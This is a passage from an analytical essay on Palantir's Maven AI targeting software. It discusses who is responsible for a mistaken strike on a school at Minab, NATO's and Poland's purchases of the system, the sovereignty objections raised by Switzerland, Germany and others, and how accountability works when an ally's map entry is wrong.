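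Palantir's share of the responsibility depends on facts that are not public. The New Arab does not identify the platform with the alerts as Maven, so Palantir may have had nothing to do with them. If Maven listed the school without showing how old the data was, Palantir or the officials who approved the design made the mistake harder to see, but if it showed the age plainly, Palantir has a good defence. US courts have long protected military contractors from many lawsuits over equipment built to government specifications, so the Pentagon's contract terms are a more realistic way to influence the design than a lawsuit by the families.

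Two of the reported steps at Minab were individual decisions, one to leave the entry unchanged after an analyst had questioned it and the other to bypass the alerts. Investigators should be able to identify who made each decision. After the Vincennes, Crist's superiors reviewed and rejected his letter of censure to a single officer. It would be even easier to blame only the system for Minab, because the error developed over about ten years and involved several organisations.

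### Civilian harm before and after Maven

The Minab strike alone can't show whether Maven makes such errors more or less common. That requires comparing many strikes. The closest attempt so far is Airwars's investigation of early US use of AI in Somalia, where civilian harm rose after the military introduced the software.

But in March 2017, shortly before the Pentagon began Project Maven, Trump loosened the restrictions on US strikes in parts of Somalia. More strikes would probably kill more civilians whatever software the analysts used. For example, if strikes rose from 10 to 40 a year and civilian deaths from 5 to 20, the number of deaths per strike would stay the same.

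Dividing deaths by the number of strikes does not fully solve the problem, because looser rules can also make each strike riskier by letting commanders attack on thinner evidence or with more people nearby. If deaths per strike rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cause could be the software, the rules or both, and good software might even have prevented a larger rise. A fair comparison needs strikes carried out under the same rules, some with Maven and some without. The Pentagon has the records to attempt one, including which analysts used the software and when, but outside researchers have to rely on witnesses, local news and the military's brief announcements.

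## NATO and Poland adopt Maven

Since 2025, NATO's headquarters have used their own version of Maven. NATO has 32 member governments, so an analyst from one country may write an entry that a general from another acts on. By contrast, the agency that kept the Minab database, the commanders who approved the target and the crew that fired the missile all answered to one government, which could question them all.

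### From Belgium to Norfolk

The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys technology for the alliance, completed the purchase of Maven on 25 March 2025. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) says the purchase took six months from stating the requirement to acquiring the system, and was one of the fastest in NATO's history. NATO did not disclose the price, according to Defense Daily's *NATO Acquires Maven For Military Planning And Operations Office*. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) notes that other members were arguing with Washington at the time over tariffs, Ukraine and the future of the alliance.

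Staff first tried the software in an exercise that May. In August more than 100 people took user or developer courses at NATO's exercise centre in Norway (Joint Warfare Centre, 2025). By March 2026 Maven was running at NATO's military headquarters in Belgium (SHAPE) and at the joint force command in Brunssum, in the Netherlands. The joint force command in Norfolk, Virginia, was due to start integrating it in April or May. Vice Admiral James Morley, Norfolk's deputy commander, said the command was only "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us" and urged care about how people put data in and take it out (Rozouvan, 2026, *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*).

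It is unclear whether Norfolk kept to that schedule. On 22 June NATO declared that Maven had met all the requirements of its operational command, and its security board cleared the system for the alliance's classified network. The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) adds that this allows NATO to install Maven at all the subordinate headquarters, so some evidently did not have it yet.

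The same announcement describes extensive testing in exercises, but the results it mentions are about writing exercise scripts and generating the opposing force's responses, functions that help the organisers run an exercise. It gives no error rate for the map.

Two US Army officers led the eight-person team behind NATO's Maven, which now has more than 10,000 users, according to AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*.

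### Poland's $300 million contract

Poland signed its own contract on 27 November 2026, after talks that began in 2023. *Poland strikes deal with US tech firm for military AI tool* (Jones, 2026) reports that the Polish version will be called Saturn. The contract costs about $300 million for five years, starting when Poland's cyber defence command puts the system into use. That is about $60 million a year, compared with an average of $96 million a year under the US Army's original 2024 contract for Maven.

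Every branch of the Polish armed forces will use Saturn, according to *Palantir signs another major government defense deal* (Udinmwen, 2026). The defence ministry says the system is for logistics, cyber defence, training, reconnaissance and command (*Ministry of Defense happy with purchase of AI from Palantir*, Warsaw Business Journal, 2026). It will also propose possible courses of action (*Poland Purchases Palantir’s Maven Software*, Weeks, 2026).

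| | NATO | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Undisclosed | About $300 million over five years |
| Where the data are | NATO's own servers and data centres | Polish military infrastructure |
| Palantir's access | Its engineers have worked alongside NATO's developers | None, and no means of remote shutdown, according to the ministry |
| Who controls updates | NATO, according to the programme's director | Unclear |
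| Language models | Mistral and Meta, with more planned | Unclear |

It is also unclear who will maintain Saturn. If Palantir has no access, Polish staff must install each update and diagnose faults themselves, or Palantir's engineers must work under supervision at a Polish base. Either arrangement can be secure, but unless the Poles can read and change the source code, they still depend on Palantir for the contents of each update.

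In early November, activists and politicians from three parties warned that the army could lose control of sensitive data and demanded an audit, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Tajna umowa MON z amerykańskim gigantem AI?* (2026). An earlier confidential agreement between the defence ministry and Palantir had added to the suspicion. Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, the defence minister, said that Palantir had received no classified data under it (Interia Biznes' *Kontrowersje wokół współpracy MON z Palantirem*, 2026).

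The ministry responded to the demand for an audit by saying that Polish intelligence services had vetted the software, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Experts criticize Poland’s deal with Palantir* (2026). The services have good reason to search carefully for a backdoor. But they report to the same government that wanted the system, and the public can't see what they tested.

### One map for 32 countries

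The best argument for a shared system is that NATO countries have struggled for about a decade to connect their separate national systems through common technical standards. That effort grew out of problems in Afghanistan. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the NATO team's head of AI, told AFCEA that it had produced "incremental, really hard progress". His team connected 15 systems to Maven in under a year, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026).

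Compatibility with NATO was a key reason for Poland's choice (Rzeczpospolita's *Polskie wojsko kupuje amerykański system. MON zdecydował*, 2026). If Russia attacked, a Polish division and the headquarters at Brunssum would need to see the same river crossing at the same time. The drawback is that NATO achieves this compatibility partly by using a shared supplier in place of a common standard that any company can build to.

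Maven can also limit what each user sees on the shared map. Countries attach conditions to the intelligence they give NATO, and the software can enforce them automatically. Lubecke gives the example of a commercial satellite image that a country has marked "not for targeting". Maven keeps the image out of the targeting staff's workflow, so they can't use it by mistake.

This is better than trusting people to remember a rule, but it could backfire. Suppose the image shows a new fence between a naval base and a school. The label would stop an officer from using the image to choose a target, but it might also stop him from seeing the fence and cancelling the strike. A second label, such as "may be used to rule out a target", would solve this if countries agreed to it.

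Hidden sources also make it harder to tell whether two reports confirm each other. Suppose Poland and Germany both report a gun at the same farm, and each report has a 10% chance of being wrong. If they used separate drones and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. If both relied on the same American satellite image, it is still 10%. A commander who sees only which countries reported the gun might treat the second case like the first. The software could warn him that the reports share a source without identifying it.

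### What Washington could still cut off

Poland's assurance that Palantir can't shut Saturn down remotely addresses the risk of a sudden loss, but the system would still decline gradually if the US government stopped Palantir from supporting it. The map would work at first. Over the following months, newly discovered security flaws would stay open and the image models would become less accurate as the enemy changed its vehicles and camouflage. A Polish headquarters would then have to retrain the models itself, work that companies did for Maven in 2022.

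A country can lose access to data faster than it loses software. In March 2025 the US government temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images supplied through one of its programmes. Commenting on Poland's plans, an information-security specialist cited by Polskie Radio warned that a change in geopolitics can restrict access to foreign systems.

Poland already depends on the United States for fighter aircraft, rocket launchers and Patriot missiles, and Saturn adds to that dependence. If relations broke down, Poland would lose its command software and the spare parts for its aircraft at the same time, which is a reason to keep some of these systems under separate control.

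The language models are the easiest part of NATO's Maven to replace. The system can run models from different companies, including the French firm Mistral. Mistral and Meta have released models that users can download and run on their own servers, so a supplier can't easily withdraw them.

### What the Swiss army concluded

The best-known case against buying comes from Switzerland, which is neutral and outside NATO. In June 2024 Palantir's head of Europe approached the Swiss army chief, Thomas Süssli, at a conference in Singapore and suggested, among other things, a tool for measuring the readiness of military units. The army staff then wrote a report of about 20 pages on whether to use Palantir's software, and gave it to Süssli that December.

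Fichter, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *Wie hartnäckig Palantir die Schweiz umwarb*, quote the report, which they obtained for the Swiss magazine Republik. The staff called the software's performance "impressive" but warned of dependence on an American supplier and a loss of national sovereignty. They also warned that the US government and its intelligence services could view sensitive data, and that statistical associations could draw attention to the wrong people. They advised the army to consider alternatives and do without Palantir.

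The passages that Fichter and colleagues quote describe neither a leak nor a technical test that found one, though some retellings treat them as proof that Palantir passes data to American spies. The Swiss defence ministry called the wording a precautionary weighing of risks. Palantir says the fear is unfounded because customers always keep full control of their data (Fichter, Meyer and colleagues, 2025, *Warum Palantir zum Risiko für die Schweiz wird*). A spokesperson told the Morning Star that there was "no truth to it whatsoever".

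Palantir also went to court in Zurich to make Republik print its replies. The court rejected 22 of its 23 requests, according to Swissinfo's *Palantir loses legal challenge against Swiss investigative magazine*. The ruling doesn't settle who is right about access. The judges found that most of the disputed passages were interpretation, opinion or reports of what others alleged, which carry no right of reply. The one reply they allowed concerned the origins of a Palantir product.

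How serious the legal risk is depends on who holds the data. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that a company under US jurisdiction possesses or controls, even if the servers are abroad. *Poland Signs $300 Million Palantir Deal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Poland keeps the servers and the encryption keys. If so, Palantir should have nothing to hand over. The Swiss objection about access is therefore weaker against Saturn than against a system that Palantir hosts, though the Swiss objection about dependence applies to both. Switzerland also had less to gain, since it has no NATO headquarters to share a map with.

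### Germany, France and the Netherlands

Germany reached much the same conclusion as the Swiss. In April 2026 Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads its cyber force, ruled Palantir out of the armed forces' planned cloud and AI project. He said it was currently "unthinkable" to give industry personnel access to national datasets, according to Grosswald's *Bundeswehr Will Not Use Palantir for Military Cloud and AI Project*. Yet a German general, Markus Laubenthal, welcomed the Maven purchase as chief of staff at SHAPE. German officers may use Maven in NATO posts and another system at home, which would raise the old problem of connecting the two.

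France tested its own AI command system, Arcadia, in a NATO exercise in 2026. General Patrick Justel of the French army staff described it as a response to Maven and asked whether France should "adopt Maven blindly" or look for other solutions. The Dutch House of Representatives has called for a European alternative to Palantir within two years. AFCEA mentions both briefly, and neither is evidence that a European product can already do what Maven does for 10,000 people.

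Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Maven team, blames much of the criticism on misinformation. He told AFCEA that NATO has "full sovereignty" because it owns the data, runs the servers and controls the updates. He also points out that French, German, Finnish and British companies have connected their products to Maven. This gives European firms work but also makes their products partly dependent on Palantir's platform. Governments looking for alternatives worry about whether NATO could maintain the software without Palantir, which David's definition of sovereignty does not cover.

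### Ukraine's Delta

Ukraine's own map, Delta, began with Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that worked on drones and software for the army. The defence ministry later took Delta over. The map combines drone video, satellite images and sensor data with reports from soldiers, and civilians can send sightings through a government chatbot.

A civilian's report may be mistaken or come from a Russian agent. Ukrainian analysts are supposed to check sightings against other sources, for example by sending a drone. This resembles the work of the battalion intelligence officer in the earlier example and can fail in the same ways. There seems to be no public figure for how many of Delta's entries are false.

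National ownership has not prevented attacks on Delta either. In December 2022 Ukraine's computer emergency team warned that attackers were sending Delta's users fake messages about security certificates to install software that would steal their files. Ukraine also allowed parts of Delta to run on cloud servers abroad, where Russian missiles could not reach them. The main benefit to Ukraine of building its own system was that it could change the software without asking a supplier.

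### When another country's entry is wrong

If a Polish analyst labels a farm trailer as artillery and the entry reaches NATO's map, a Dutch general could order a strike that a Norwegian aircraft carries out. The general still has to verify the target. He may reasonably rely on an ally's report, but less so if he had time to ask for the picture and didn't. Norway is responsible for what its aircraft does. Poland may carry the least legal risk even though it made the mistake, because it would normally share legal responsibility only if it had knowingly helped with an unlawful attack.

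In 2015 Dutch aircraft in the US-led coalition against Islamic State bombed a bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija. The explosives inside devastated the neighbourhood and killed at least 70 civilians. The Dutch government did not publicly acknowledge its part until 2019. In 2025 a Dutch commission concluded that the Netherlands had relied on American intelligence that it could not properly examine.

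NATO's 2021 AI strategy lists six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. It requires "clear human responsibility" and ways to review how a system reached its output. These principles would rule out blaming the software for the trailer, but they don't settle whether the analyst, the general or the pilot's government should answer for it, or which country investigates.

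They may also be hard to reconcile with the NATO team's goals. Lubecke told AFCEA that machines have to communicate directly with each other, with people getting involved only "when they have to", though he wants people to remain able to change the outcome. With fewer people handling each entry, fewer would be able to explain it afterwards.

As a safeguard, each country in a coalition has an officer, known as the red card holder, who can veto the use of its forces. To use the veto well, the officer needs to know who made an entry, when, from what kind of source, and whether anyone has disputed it. NATO could show the officer this without naming the source. After a mistaken strike, investigators would need the full record. NATO controls the log on its own servers, but if the entry came from Saturn, the record of who typed it would be on Polish servers. Poles are reassured about Palantir by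 the promise that no outsider can access their data, but that promise would also apply to investigators unless Poland agreed beforehand to give them access.
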